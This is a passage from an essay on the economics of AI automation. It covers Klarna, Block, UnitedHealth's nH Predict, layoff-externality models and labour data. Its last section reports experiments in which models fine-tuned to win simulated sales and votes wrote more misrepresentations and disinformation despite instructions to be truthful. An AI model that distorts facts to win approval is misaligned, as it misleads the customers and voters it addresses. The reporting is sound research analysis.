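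These are all the company's own statements, and they don't show whether customers were better off. Repeat inquiries can fall because a chatbot solves more problems or because people give up. The assistant could also have been faster than the human agents only because it took easier questions. The engineer and writer Gergely Orosz tested it and found it "underwhelming", because it recited Klarna's documents and then quickly passed him to a person. But he praised it for not making things up, and a quick handover is what a customer with an unusual problem needs.

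In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". He wanted customers to always be able to reach a human. CX Today's *Klarna Grapples with AI-Led Customer Service* noted that this seemed to contradict the company's earlier figures. His statement and the figures could both be true, because an average satisfaction score can stay level while service gets worse for the minority with difficult cases.

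Klarna's return to human agents was smaller than the headlines suggested. Ivanova (2025) reported in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* that the company had only two of the new freelance agents at that point and was still not replacing employees who left. According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, Klarna hoped the freelancers would eventually replace the few thousand human agents it outsourced. So Klarna had never stopped using people for support, and much of the plan was to change which people it used. Less than two weeks later, Siemiatkowski was clarifying his remarks, as March (2025) reported in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*.

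By the third quarter of 2025, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of more than 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million. CX Dive noted that customer service and operations cost $50 million that quarter, up from $42 million a year earlier. Active users had grown by 32% to 114 million, so the cost per user fell from about $0.49 to $0.44. Forrester analyst Kate Leggett told CX Dive that customers had complained of generic answers, and that Klarna had neglected the longer-term effect of bad service while preparing to sell shares to the public. In its report for the first quarter of 2025, before it returned to hiring human agents, Klarna had said that satisfaction did not drop after it introduced the assistant, but none of its figures gives the share of customers who gave up.

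Klarna's total headcount fell from about 5,527 in 2022 to around 2,907 by 2025. The company did this by not replacing people who left, according to Entrepreneur's *Here’s How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half*, and the remaining staff benefited from a 60% rise in pay. The people Klarna might otherwise have hired are even harder to trace than dismissed workers, because they have no connection with the company.

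### Job cuts at Salesforce and Block

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) mentions that the software company Salesforce replaced 4,000 customer-support workers with AI. Marc Benioff, its chief executive, said in September 2025 that the support team had shrunk from 9,000 people to about 5,000. Salesforce also said it had moved hundreds of support staff to other departments, so fewer than 4,000 people may have been dismissed. Salesforce sells the kind of AI agent it was using, which gave Benioff a reason to make the reduction sound impressive.

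Block, which owns the payment services Square and Cash App, made a larger cut, announcing in February 2026 that it was laying off more than 4,000 of its 10,000-plus employees (Fortune, 2026). Chief executive Jack Dorsey told shareholders that a much smaller team using Block's AI tools could "do more and do it better". In *Block’s CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months*, Estrada (2026) reports that chief financial officer Amrita Ahuja credited tools such as goose, which Block had built itself.

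AI may not have been the only reason for Block's layoffs. Mason points out in *Jack Dorsey’s Block slashes nearly half its staff in AI bet* that the company had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged. It had 13,000 employees in late 2023, when Dorsey admitted that hiring had outpaced the business, and it had been trying to shrink for two years before it gave AI as the explanation.

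The cuts have gone well by the measures Block reports. In August Dorsey said the company was developing and shipping products faster (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*). Adjusted operating income for the third quarter rose to $923 million, from $480 million a year earlier (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026, *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*). Losses on transactions and loans also rose, by 65.6% to $601.7 million. Shaju and Srivastava link the increase in losses to the growth of Block's lending, and nothing in the results ties it to the layoffs.

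In February, Dorsey had argued for one big cut because repeated rounds destroy morale and trust. On 4 November, the day after the strong results, Block told more employees that it was cutting their jobs, including some in customer operations and risk operations. Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, which relays reporting by Business Insider, says the notice mentioned "better tools to handle routine tasks" without naming AI. Block has not said how many people this affects.

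The same article puts the cost of the February cuts at $495 million in restructuring charges and the expected saving at $800 million to $900 million a year, so the layoffs would pay for themselves in about seven months. This calculation includes severance because Block has to pay it. It omits the months a former employee then spends looking for work and any extra minutes a shopkeeper spends trying to reach someone about a frozen payment.

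### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The insurer UnitedHealth owns naviHealth, which makes a tool called nH Predict. The tool forecasts how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital, based on a database of about six million other patients. In November 2023, families of patients in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of America's public health insurance for older people, sued UnitedHealth over the tool. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days because of the tool, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

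Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, traces the tool's widely quoted "90% error rate" to the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of denials were overturned when patients appealed, but that only about 0.2% of patients did. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the error rate across all denials is likely to be lower. At these rates, the insurer would face 20 appeals for every 10,000 denials and lose 18 of them. The other 9,982 denials would stand, and if only one in ten of those was wrong, almost a thousand people would go without care they were entitled to.

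Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, also reports that Medicare Advantage insurers as a whole denied 3.2 million requests for approval of care in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of those appeals, leaving some 2.8 million denials unchallenged. These figures cover decisions made with and without algorithms, so they provide little evidence about nH Predict itself. But because so few denials are appealed, an insurer cannot use the number of successful appeals to measure how often it makes a mistake.

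The best evidence about the tool's objective comes from naviHealth's internal documents. The medical news site STAT reported in 2023 that the company had set a target for patients' rehabilitation stays to come within 1% of the days the algorithm predicted, and that staff who missed it risked discipline, whatever the patient's doctor thought. That would turn a forecast into a target. It would also weaken the handover rule, because human reviewers are supposed to catch the algorithm's mistakes and can't catch many if they have to agree with it almost every time. A separate suit against the insurer Cigna alleges that a system called PxDx similarly let doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second.

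UnitedHealth says nH Predict is only a guide to the care a patient may need and doesn't make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a judge dismissed several of the families' claims but let their contract claims go ahead. By late September 2026, UnitedHealth had been required to hand over internal information, and the case was still going. A similar case against Humana, which also used the tool, was continuing too. The claim that the algorithm caused people to lose care they were entitled to is still unproven.

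### Benchmarks built from paid work

AI developers measure their models on many of the tasks that deployers want to automate. In February 2025, OpenAI released SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of more than 1,400 programming jobs from the freelance site Upwork. Clients had paid a total of $1 million for the work, and a model's score is the amount it would have earned. In September 2025, OpenAI released GDPval, which covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, and other experts compared the models' work with a human's without knowing which was which. When GDPval was launched, the experts rated the best model's work at least as good as the human's in just under half of the comparisons. Three months later, OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2.

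These benchmarks are much closer to useful work than school exams or puzzles are. But the price of a task reflects what the work is worth to the client, and an expert grader judges the finished document. If the task is to write a letter refusing a refund, an expert may rightly prefer the clearer and more polite letter, even if the customer was entitled to the money. A developer who improves a model's score on such tasks makes it more useful to deployers, but not necessarily better for the people who receive the letters.

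Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude into automation, where a person hands over a task with little further involvement, and augmentation, where the person works on the task with Claude, learns from it or has it check their work. In the September 2025 edition, 77% of use by businesses that had built Claude into their own software counted as automation, compared with about half of conversations in Anthropic's chat app. By November 2025, augmentation was ahead in the app, at 52% to 45%.

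Business use of AI looks more automated than individual use partly because companies connect models to their software to send them tasks without someone typing each one. Conversations also don't show what happened to anyone's job. A lawyer who has a model summarize a whole contract may spend the afternoon with more clients, while a team that works closely with a model may need two fewer people next year.

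### What narrow goals get right

A company can check within a month whether it has met a narrow goal, such as having a chatbot close more tickets at a lower cost. It could argue for years about whether the chatbot makes society better off. Many AI projects miss even their narrow goals. According to Ivanova, an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives found that only one in four AI projects delivered the promised return. McDonald's gave up on AI drive-through ordering after three years of errors, including an order for 260 Chicken McNuggets. Customers notice such a mistake at once and it costs the restaurant money, so in this case the company's metric was aligned with its customers' interests.

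Narrow goals also limit the damage a system can do. A support chatbot that can only track parcels and issue refunds under $100 can't do much harm in trying to raise its containment rate. Giving it a broader goal, such as customers' happiness, would require more access to their data and more freedom to act, and the shop would still need a proxy for happiness.

Narrow automation often improves the service as well. Advisers at the cosmetics company L'Oréal used to spend ten minutes clicking through about 15 screens to give a customer a discount code. According to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026), they now type a single prompt, and AI has cut the time spent handling a case by 64%. The time saved comes from clicking, so the customer presumably loses nothing. A tool at the equipment maker Schneider Electric halves the time engineers spend on maintenance reports,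 and MIT Sloan adds that it helps them apply their expertise in the field.

Stronger evidence comes from *Generative AI at Work* (2025), in which Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies, and the agents decided whether to use them. Agents with access resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. The least experienced agents improved in speed and quality, customers were more polite, and fewer asked to speak to a manager. The employer could have judged the project only by issues resolved per hour and still made a choice that was good for most of its workers and customers.

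The most experienced agents gained little speed, and the quality of their work fell slightly. The assistant had learned partly from how the best agents handled their conversations, so it passed on their skill to less experienced colleagues. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond ask whether companies should pay workers for this contribution. A company that measured only issues resolved per hour would credit it to the colleagues who used the suggestions.

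## Whether firms automate more than is good for society

Klarna's chatbot answers most customers by itself, while the assistant that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied suggests replies to a human agent. Both make support cheaper, and a company choosing between them will mostly ask which one saves more. The support staff have more at stake, because an assistant can make beginners more useful while a chatbot can replace them. Some economists argue that companies replace workers more often than is good for society, and in one model they do so more often than is good for the companies themselves.

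### Three tools for an aircraft mechanic

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) imagine three AI tools that an airline might buy for its maintenance hangars. American aircraft mechanics and technicians need vocational training and a federal certificate, and their median pay was $79,000 in 2024.

The Aviation Maintenance Automator uses cameras, microphones and thermal sensors on a hard hat to give an untrained worker step-by-step instructions. Its makers promise that "any kid with a screwdriver" can service a plane. Mechanics' pay falls even if the airline hires more of them, because their training is no longer scarce.

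Trained mechanics send the AMT Assistant photographs and test data, and it suggests further tests, checks the regulations and fills in the paperwork. It lets mechanics take on harder repairs, but it also lets beginners do jobs that airlines used to reserve for veterans. AMT Liftoff trains mechanics to maintain spacecraft. Hardly anyone does this work yet, so the newcomers take nothing away from existing specialists.

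All three tools could lower the airline's costs, but they affect the value of expertise differently. That value depends on scarcity as well as usefulness. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both keep people from colliding, but the guards earn about $40,000 a year and the controllers about $145,000. Almost any adult can learn to be a crossing guard in three days.

Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five types.

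| Type | Example | Effect on the value of workers' expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Unclear, because electricians do more but each job may sell for less |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Unclear, for the same reason |
| Automating | A robot that installs cable | Falls |
| Expertise-levelling | A blood oximeter, which lets a technician do work that once took a laboratory | Rises for newcomers, may fall for specialists |
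| Task-creating | Fibre-optic networks, which electricians had to learn to install | Rises |

They call only the task-creating type unambiguously "pro-worker". It has mattered a great deal, since more than six in ten American workers in 2018 worked in occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. But after 1980 much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial, so it did little to help the factory and office workers without degrees whose tasks had been automated.

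A tool's type can depend on the objective a company gives it. Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant for cleaners, suggests products and techniques and checks the finished work. Amazon uses its Flex app to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two are technically similar and differ mainly in intention. They say they cannot tell whether employers will eventually use the cleaners' assistant the way Amazon uses Flex.

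### Why a company might pay for the wrong machine

Acemoglu and colleagues think several incentives discourage companies from buying assistants, even if assistants raise productivity and a company seeking profit should therefore buy them without encouragement. One of these incentives involves rents, the part of a wage that exceeds what the worker could earn elsewhere.

Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour and could get $20 in another job. A machine can do the same work for $25. The company saves $5 an hour by buying it, and the worker loses $10. If the $20 reflects what the worker would produce in the other job, the economy has used $25 worth of machinery to free $20 worth of labour, so total output falls even though the company's profit rises. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms do aim automation at tasks where workers earn well above what they could get elsewhere. Managers in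 conflict with a union have a similar reason to prefer a machine, because it strengthens their bargaining position.

Taxes can also lead firms to automate. The effective American tax rate is 25.5% on labour but 5% on software and equipment, according to MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026). If these rates were simply added to the price, $20 of labour would cost an employer $25.10, and a $22 machine that does the same work would cost $23.10. The employer would buy the machine, even though it uses more resources.

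Developers have their own reasons to build AI that replaces workers. The leading developers already know how to make and sell automation software, and start-ups that hope to sell to them, or to be bought by them, build products that fit that business. Acemoglu and colleagues also blame the field's ambition to create artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that exceed all human capabilities. A laboratory that expects AGI within a few years has little reason to develop tools that help workers do their jobs, such as an assistant for electricians.

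They doubt that AGI is close, and much of their optimism about assistants depends on that doubt. They argue that an automatic system has to be right almost every time, whereas an adviser can be useful despite frequent mistakes because an expert is there to catch them. This argument weakens as AI becomes more reliable at expert work.

Their evidence that too little money goes into assistants is thin. They acknowledge that no authoritative estimates exist and call the evidence on where AI investment goes "anecdotal". Yet they write in the abstract of their February paper that market failures lead to "systematic underinvestment" in pro-worker AI. The abstract of the working-paper version, *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026), has the wording "may lead to underinvestment", which fits the evidence better.

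One good field example of what a helpful tool can achieve comes from China, where delivery workers have to phone customers to get into locked buildings. This put workers with hearing impairments at a disadvantage. In 2024 a delivery platform added a chatbot that converts speech to text and text to speech. The gap in customer reviews between these workers and the rest closed, and the workers with impairments then outperformed the others, probably because they had more experience. The example shows that simple tools like this can work very well, but not how many others companies have passed over.

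### Whether "pro-worker" means anything

The economist Joshua Gans also wants technology that makes incomes more equal, but he thinks the definition of a pro-worker tool contradicts itself. Such a tool is supposed to expand what workers can do and also make their expertise more valuable. But expertise is valuable partly because few people have it, so a tool that spreads it widely will tend to lower its price.

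Gans compares this with schools. When few people could read, those who could benefited greatly, until universal education ended their advantage. Under the five types, education would count as merely expertise-levelling, with a "mixed" effect on workers, yet hardly anyone would call it bad for them. The support assistant that helped beginners and did little for experienced workers is classed the same way.

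Gans also wants someone to identify what the market is failing to price before governments steer AI, as economists did with fossil fuels when they decided the problem was that nobody paid for the pollution. He finds it hard to connect the market failures that Acemoglu and colleagues discuss with their nine policy proposals, which include more AI expertise in government and looser occupational licensing.

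He is right that the definition is a poor guide to which tools deserve public money. A robot can displace electricians and still leave society better off, and nobody knows in advance which type a new tool will turn out to be. But the example of the $25 machine does resolve his question about prices. The $30 wage is more than it costs society to have the worker do the job, so a company that responds to the wage automates too much. The example supports correcting the price more than it supports subsidizing tools that somebody has labelled pro-worker.

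*The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, takes Gans's argument further. It gives the example of cash machines, which made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and moved tellers into customer service. It predicts that AI will raise productivity and that higher wages will "eventually follow". They may, but British handloom weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early decades of the nineteenth century, as Acemoglu and colleagues point out, and British wages recovered too late for many of the weavers.

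### How firms can automate away their own customers

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe a different market failure in *The AI Layoff Trap*. Workers are also customers, so they spend less when a firm replaces them. The firm keeps the whole saving, but the lost sales are spread across all the firms those workers used to buy from.

Their model has N identical firms in one sector. A worker costs w per task and AI costs c, so automating a task saves s = w − c. The displaced worker recovers a share η of the lost wage, from a new job for instance, and would have spent a share λ of the rest in the sector. Each automated task therefore costs the firms, taken together, sales of

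ℓ = λ(1 − η)w.

Let αᵢ be the share of its tasks that firm i automates, and ᾱ the average share across all firms. Some tasks are harder to hand over than others, so each further step costs more. Compared with no automation anywhere, the firm's profit per task changes by

sαᵢ − ℓᾱ − (k/2)αᵢ²,

where k sets how fast the cost of integration rises. If one firm automates an extra task, the average moves by only 1/N as much, so the firm feels ℓ/N of the loss. It keeps automating until the saving from one more step, s − ℓ/N, equals the extra integration cost, kα. This gives

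α = (s − ℓ/N)/k.

If the firms decided together, all their shares would move at once and they would count the whole loss. They would choose

α = (s − ℓ)/k,

so the gap between the two is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k.

Suppose a task costs $1 in wages or $0.30 with AI, displaced workers recover 30% of their pay, and workers spend half their income in the sector. Then each automated task saves a firm s = 0.7 and reduces spending in the sector by ℓ = 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. With k = 1, the firms would jointly automate 35% of tasks.

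| Number of firms | Share of tasks each automates | Profit gained per $100 of original wages | Income workers lose per $100 of original wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, or all acting together | 35% | $6.13 | $24.50 |
| Two | 52.5% | $4.59 | $36.75 |
| Seven | 65% | $1.63 | $45.50 |
| Very many | 70% | $0 | $49.00 |

With very many firms, automation that looks profitable to each firm leaves all of their profits unchanged. Workers lose twice as much income as they would if the firms acted together.

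Firms can foresee the result and still automate too much. Suppose two firms agree to stop automating at 35%, but one cheats and goes to 52.5%. The cheating firm gains $7.66 per $100 of wages, instead of the $6.13 it would get by keeping the agreement. The other firm gets $3.06 and would do better to cheat as well, after which both get $4.59. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. In *Marx, Keynes, and A.I* (2026), the writer John Ganz recognises in this Marx's idea of coercive competition, under which rivalry forces each capitalist to do things that undermine capitalism as a whole.

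A partial agreement would help a little. If four of the seven firms acted as one, they would automate 50% of their tasks instead of 65%. But firms cannot easily check how much of a rival's work AI does, and each member could earn more by leaving.

### Why a tax closes the gap and a basic income does not

A tax can charge each firm for the sales its automation costs the others. With seven firms, each already bears a seventh of the $0.35 loss, so the right tax is 0.35 × 6/7 = $0.30 per automated task. The tax reduces the saving per task from $0.70 to $0.40. After subtracting its own $0.05 share of the loss, the firm chooses 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35, the joint optimum. Economists call a tax set equal to the harm done to others a Pigouvian tax.

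A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount, whether or not they have lost a job. In the model this adds a constant to spending, so each firm's sales rise by the same amount at 35% automation as at 65%, and the firm has no new reason to stop earlier. A tax on profits also fails, because a firm that keeps 80% of its profit will still choose the level of automation that makes its profit largest.

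Payments that go only to displaced workers do narrow the gap, because they raise η. Effective retraining also narrows it, as does giving workers a share of profits, since they spend some of that money in the sector. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say their result should not be read as a verdict on every form of basic income. They credit basic income with raising workers' living standards, but it doesn't slow the layoffs.

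Companies would have reason to oppose the tax. At 35% automation, each firm would pay $10.50 per $100 of original wages and, unless the government returned the money, would end up $4.38 worse off than if no firm had automated. Returning the money to firms would make them better off than without the tax, but would leave the displaced workers with no compensation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find it more natural to spend the money on the workers. They also warn that a country that adopted the tax alone could push automation abroad.

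According to Soranarak (2026), in *Paper Review*, a June revision of the paper discusses an economy in which AI does most of the work, where the tax loses its purpose and a basic income funded from profits becomes important. The March formulas already give a similar result. If integration got so easy that k fell to 0.35, full automation would be both the joint optimum and what firms would choose. A tax would then have no gap to close, and households without wages would need another source of income.

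### Where the lost spending goes

This argument depends on the sales really being lost. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test several ways the money might come back and find that the gap usually remains. Some of their assumptions may still make the problem look bigger than it is.

**Re-employment** matters most, and it can reverse the result. If displaced workers recovered 60% of their pay instead of 30%, the gap for seven firms would shrink from 30 percentage points to 17. If they moved into better jobs and earned 20% more than before, ℓ would be negative. Automation would then increase demand for all seven firms, but each would count only a seventh of that gain, so they would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think workers normally recover less than 100% of their pay, because past studies found large and lasting losses among displaced workers. This is reasonable for the first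 years after a layoff, but over decades new kinds of work have often made up the difference.

Spending by owners can also replace lost sales. In this example, it would replace all of them if owners spent half their profits in the sector and integration cost nothing. With integration costs included, seven firms would still automate 61% of their tasks, down from 65%. The last few tasks a firm automates add very little profit after integration costs, so they give the owners little extra to spend.

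The model covers a single sector and does not track money that leaves it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas believe this understates the danger, because a laid-off worker cuts spending in every sector. But the money a firm saves is also spent in other sectors. The AI supplier receives $0.30 for each task and pays its own staff and builders, and an owner who spends the profit on a boat gives work to boatbuilders. If restaurants lose sales that boatyards gain, restaurant owners are worse off, but society as a whole loses less than they do.

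Falling prices weaken the case further. In the basic model, AI produces as much per task as a person did, and firms sell everything they make. When customers have less to spend, prices drop and buyers get the same goods for less money. The revenue that firms lose is then a gain for whoever is still buying, as with other effects that work through prices. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge a version of this, noting that their measure of welfare adds up flows of money and so understates how much more people can consume where AI raises output.

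The omission can lead to odd conclusions. In the example, a planner who gave workers' income at least a third of the total weight, and owners' profits the rest, would ban automation. That would have been a bad rule for most of the past two centuries because it ignores everyone who gains from cheaper goods. The table is good evidence that competing firms could reduce both their own profits and their workers' incomes, but it is not enough to show that society as a whole would be worse off at 70% than at 35%.

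If prices are slow to fall, goods go unsold and firms lay off more people. This is a real loss, and it looks much like a recession. Central banks respond to recessions by cutting interest rates, and governments by spending more or taxing less, but the model leaves out these responses. If they kept the sector's total sales constant, ℓ would be zero, and firms would choose 70% whether they acted alone or together. The gap would close, but no jobs would be saved, and the workers would still have lost $49 of every $100. These policies also have limits, since interest rates cannot fall much below zero and general stimulus may not reach the towns or trades that lost the work.

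In the model, the case for a tax is therefore strongest when AI displaces people quickly, their new jobs pay much less, and the authorities fail to support demand. In milder conditions, the better reasons to worry about automation are that rents and taxes can make a wasteful machine look cheap, and that the workers themselves lose out.

### More competition or less

In the layoff model, competition worsens excessive automation. A monopolist takes into account all the sales lost to layoffs and stops automating at 35%, while an industry with many firms goes to 70%. Acemoglu and colleagues, however, recommend more competition, including stricter scrutiny of mergers.

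Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas write about competition among firms that use AI, such as shops and banks, whereas Acemoglu and colleagues write about competition among the companies that develop it. One market can be more competitive than the other. For example, a bank can have a hundred rivals but only three AI suppliers to choose from.

More competition among suppliers would probably make AI cheaper. If the price per task fell from $0.30 to $0.20, the jointly optimal level of automation would rise from 35% to 45%, and the level chosen by seven firms would rise from 65% to 75%. The gap would stay at 30 points, so the two recommendations are compatible as far as price is concerned.

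Competition among AI suppliers could widen the gap between how much firms automate and how much is good for society. If rival suppliers build AI that produces more per task than a person does, each firm that uses it can take customers from the others. All the firms then automate more, and their gains cancel out. Acemoglu and colleagues hope that new developers would instead offer AI that assists workers, which the current leaders neglect. But if buyers want to replace workers because of rents or taxes, new suppliers will compete to sell them replacements.

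The layoff model is also not a good argument for monopoly. It holds each firm's output fixed, so it rules out a real monopolist's ability to raise prices by producing less.

### What has happened to jobs so far

No wave of AI layoffs had arrived by November 2026. Goldman Sachs economists expect one more year of a "low-hire, low-fire" job market (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). They think AI will start to displace more workers in the years after 2027 (Cameron, 2026, *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*). Lichtenberg also mentions sceptics who think bosses keep people on for reasons that have little to do with output. If the sceptics are right, some firms may automate less than would be profitable.

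Companies can automate a good deal of work without announcing layoffs if they stop replacing workers who leave, as Klarna did. Total employment can also stay steady while many workers move between jobs. In *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, Guy Berger is reasonably confident that AI will not cause lasting mass unemployment, but he expects lower wages and costly transitions for many workers. He also expects AI to change work within jobs more than it moves workers between them.

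Call centres are a good place to look for early effects of automation, since chatbots can already do much of the work. Major American companies have cut thousands of support jobs in the United States, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*.

In the Philippines, by contrast, call-centre employment nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, reaching 2 million. This was reported by Outsource Accelerator, an outsourcing marketplace with an interest in good news about the industry, but the figures came from Fortune.

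The two trends may be connected, because American companies that close support desks at home can move part of the work to Manila. AI may encourage the move. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when language is less of a barrier. The article cites an earlier study in which automatic translation of eBay listings raised exports by 17.5%. Benjamin Shestakofsky, a sociologist at Cornell, and others told Fortune that AI's weaknesses may keep the industry going.

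The Philippine growth also looks less impressive as an annual rate, since nearly doubling in nine years takes between 7% and 8% a year. Most of those years came before ChatGPT, so the total is weak evidence about hiring since chatbots became good at support work.

None of these numbers isolates the effect of AI. American companies may also have cut support jobs because they hired too many people during the pandemic, or because customers now use apps for things they used to phone about. To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare similar call centres that adopted chatbots at different times, much as Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond did to measure an AI assistant's effect on productivity.

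Head counts also don't show what displaced workers earn in their next jobs, and the layoff model depends heavily on that. If most former call-centre staff ended up in lower-paid work, η would be below one for them.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a more direct test, which is to look for industries where profits fall during mass layoffs. Ordinary models of competition predict the opposite, since cheaper production should raise profits. Block's profits rose after its layoffs, but this is consistent with their model, in which a firm that automates ahead of its rivals does gain. The test needs data on whole industries, and so far displacement has been too small for it to detect much. They acknowledge this, and describe their contribution as identifying a vulnerability rather than diagnosing a crisis.

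## Tests of AI models told or trained to win business

Experiments can come closer to showing how a commercial goal affects a particular AI system than employment figures, which cannot isolate the effect because too much else changes at the same time. Researchers put a model in a made-up market, give it a commercial goal, and compare its behaviour with that of the same model before training, or of another model with the same goal.

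Researchers can give a model a commercial goal by training it on a commercial reward signal, much as OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on its users' approval, or by telling it to make money, without further training. A deployer can quickly rewrite a bad instruction, but a habit from training is harder to remove because the model may keep it even when told to be honest.

### Training a model on the pitches that win

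El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tried the first approach with two small open models, Qwen3-8B from Alibaba and Llama-3.1-8B from Meta. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles.

In the sales task, the model wrote two pitches for the same product. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played 20 customers with different life stories, who each commented on both pitches and picked one. El and Zou then used one of two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning discards the losing pitch and makes the model more likely to write the one that most customers preferred. Text feedback does the same and also trains the model to predict the customers' comments. Let a be the product description, m₁ and m₂ the two pitches, m\* the winner and tᵢ the comment of customer i. Text feedback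 minimises

−log π(m\* | a) − λ Σ log π(tᵢ | a, m₁, m₂),

where π is the probability the model gives to a text and λ is the weight on the comments, here 1. Setting λ to 0 gives rejection fine-tuning. Neither version has a term for whether the pitch is true.

The trained and untrained models then competed on 1,024 products, candidates or articles not used in training. GPT-4o compared each message with its source and flagged problems. The table gives the share of messages it flagged before and after text feedback.

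| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Populism in elections | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

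Nine of the ten rates rose. In one case, the description of a Garmin watch cover did not mention silicone, but after text feedback the model's pitch included "soft and flexible silicone material". In another, a post about a bombing in Pakistan gave the death toll as 80, when the article reported at least 78. The disinformation label therefore covers small errors as well as serious ones. El and Zou also count populism as a harm, though they accept that it can express genuine public feeling.

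The paper's headline figures are relative increases, which look large when the starting rate is low. Qwen's 188.6% rise in social media disinformation was from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49, a substantial change that appeared in all three runs of the check. Llama's 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more pitches in 1,024. Its rate was the same before and after training in two of the three runs of that check, so the whole increase comes from the other run.

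The abstract also pairs some gains with harms from a different model or training method. For sales, it pairs a 6.3% gain with a 14.0% rise in misrepresentation. The gain is Llama's after rejection fine-tuning, when misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise came with text feedback, when the gain was 5.9%. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's 4.9% gain after text feedback with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation and 12.5% rise in populism after rejection fine-tuning, when Qwen gained only 2.4%. Llama's own increases were 26.2% and 8.5%, so the pairing understates the rise in disinformation and overstates the rise in populism. The social media figures all come from the same model and training method. All the gains are percentage points above an even split, so a "6.3% increase in sales" means simulated customers preferred the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time.

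Llama's social media posts became more accurate with training. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about omitted attributes would predict a decline in accuracy only if accuracy and popularity competed for the same resources, and for Llama they apparently did not.

Other results also suggest that a model's win rate and its rate of misrepresentation don't always rise together. After rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's sales pitches won only 50.1% of comparisons with the untrained model's, yet misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers described by age, sex, education, income and type of area instead of by life story. With these customers, text feedback raised Qwen's win rate to almost 58%, while misrepresentation rose by only 6%, less than the variation between checks. Across both models and methods, populism and misrepresentation still rose with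 this second audience, while election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the untrained model's, in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulated result. But they only chose between descriptions and didn't receive the products, so they couldn't discover, for example, that a watch cover wasn't silicone. El and Zou point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications, which might weaken the effect.

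The models had explicit instructions to stay truthful, so where deception rose, the training had outweighed the instructions. Developers can refuse to let customers train their models for some purposes. El and Zou found that OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected their attempt to train a model on election material, but they found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

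### A year in the vending business

Andon Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, studies the second approach, in which a model is told to make money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the two companies had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. They told it to make a profit by stocking popular products, and Anthropic reported that it came close to success but failed in some curious ways. By August that year, the start-up had seven real vending machines with more than 500 users and $14,000 in sales, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

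Most of the evidence comes from Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending business for a simulated year. The agent finds suppliers and bargains with them by email, orders stock, sets prices and handles complaints. Some suppliers try to cheat it. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the headline score as the average final balance over five runs. Each run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed.

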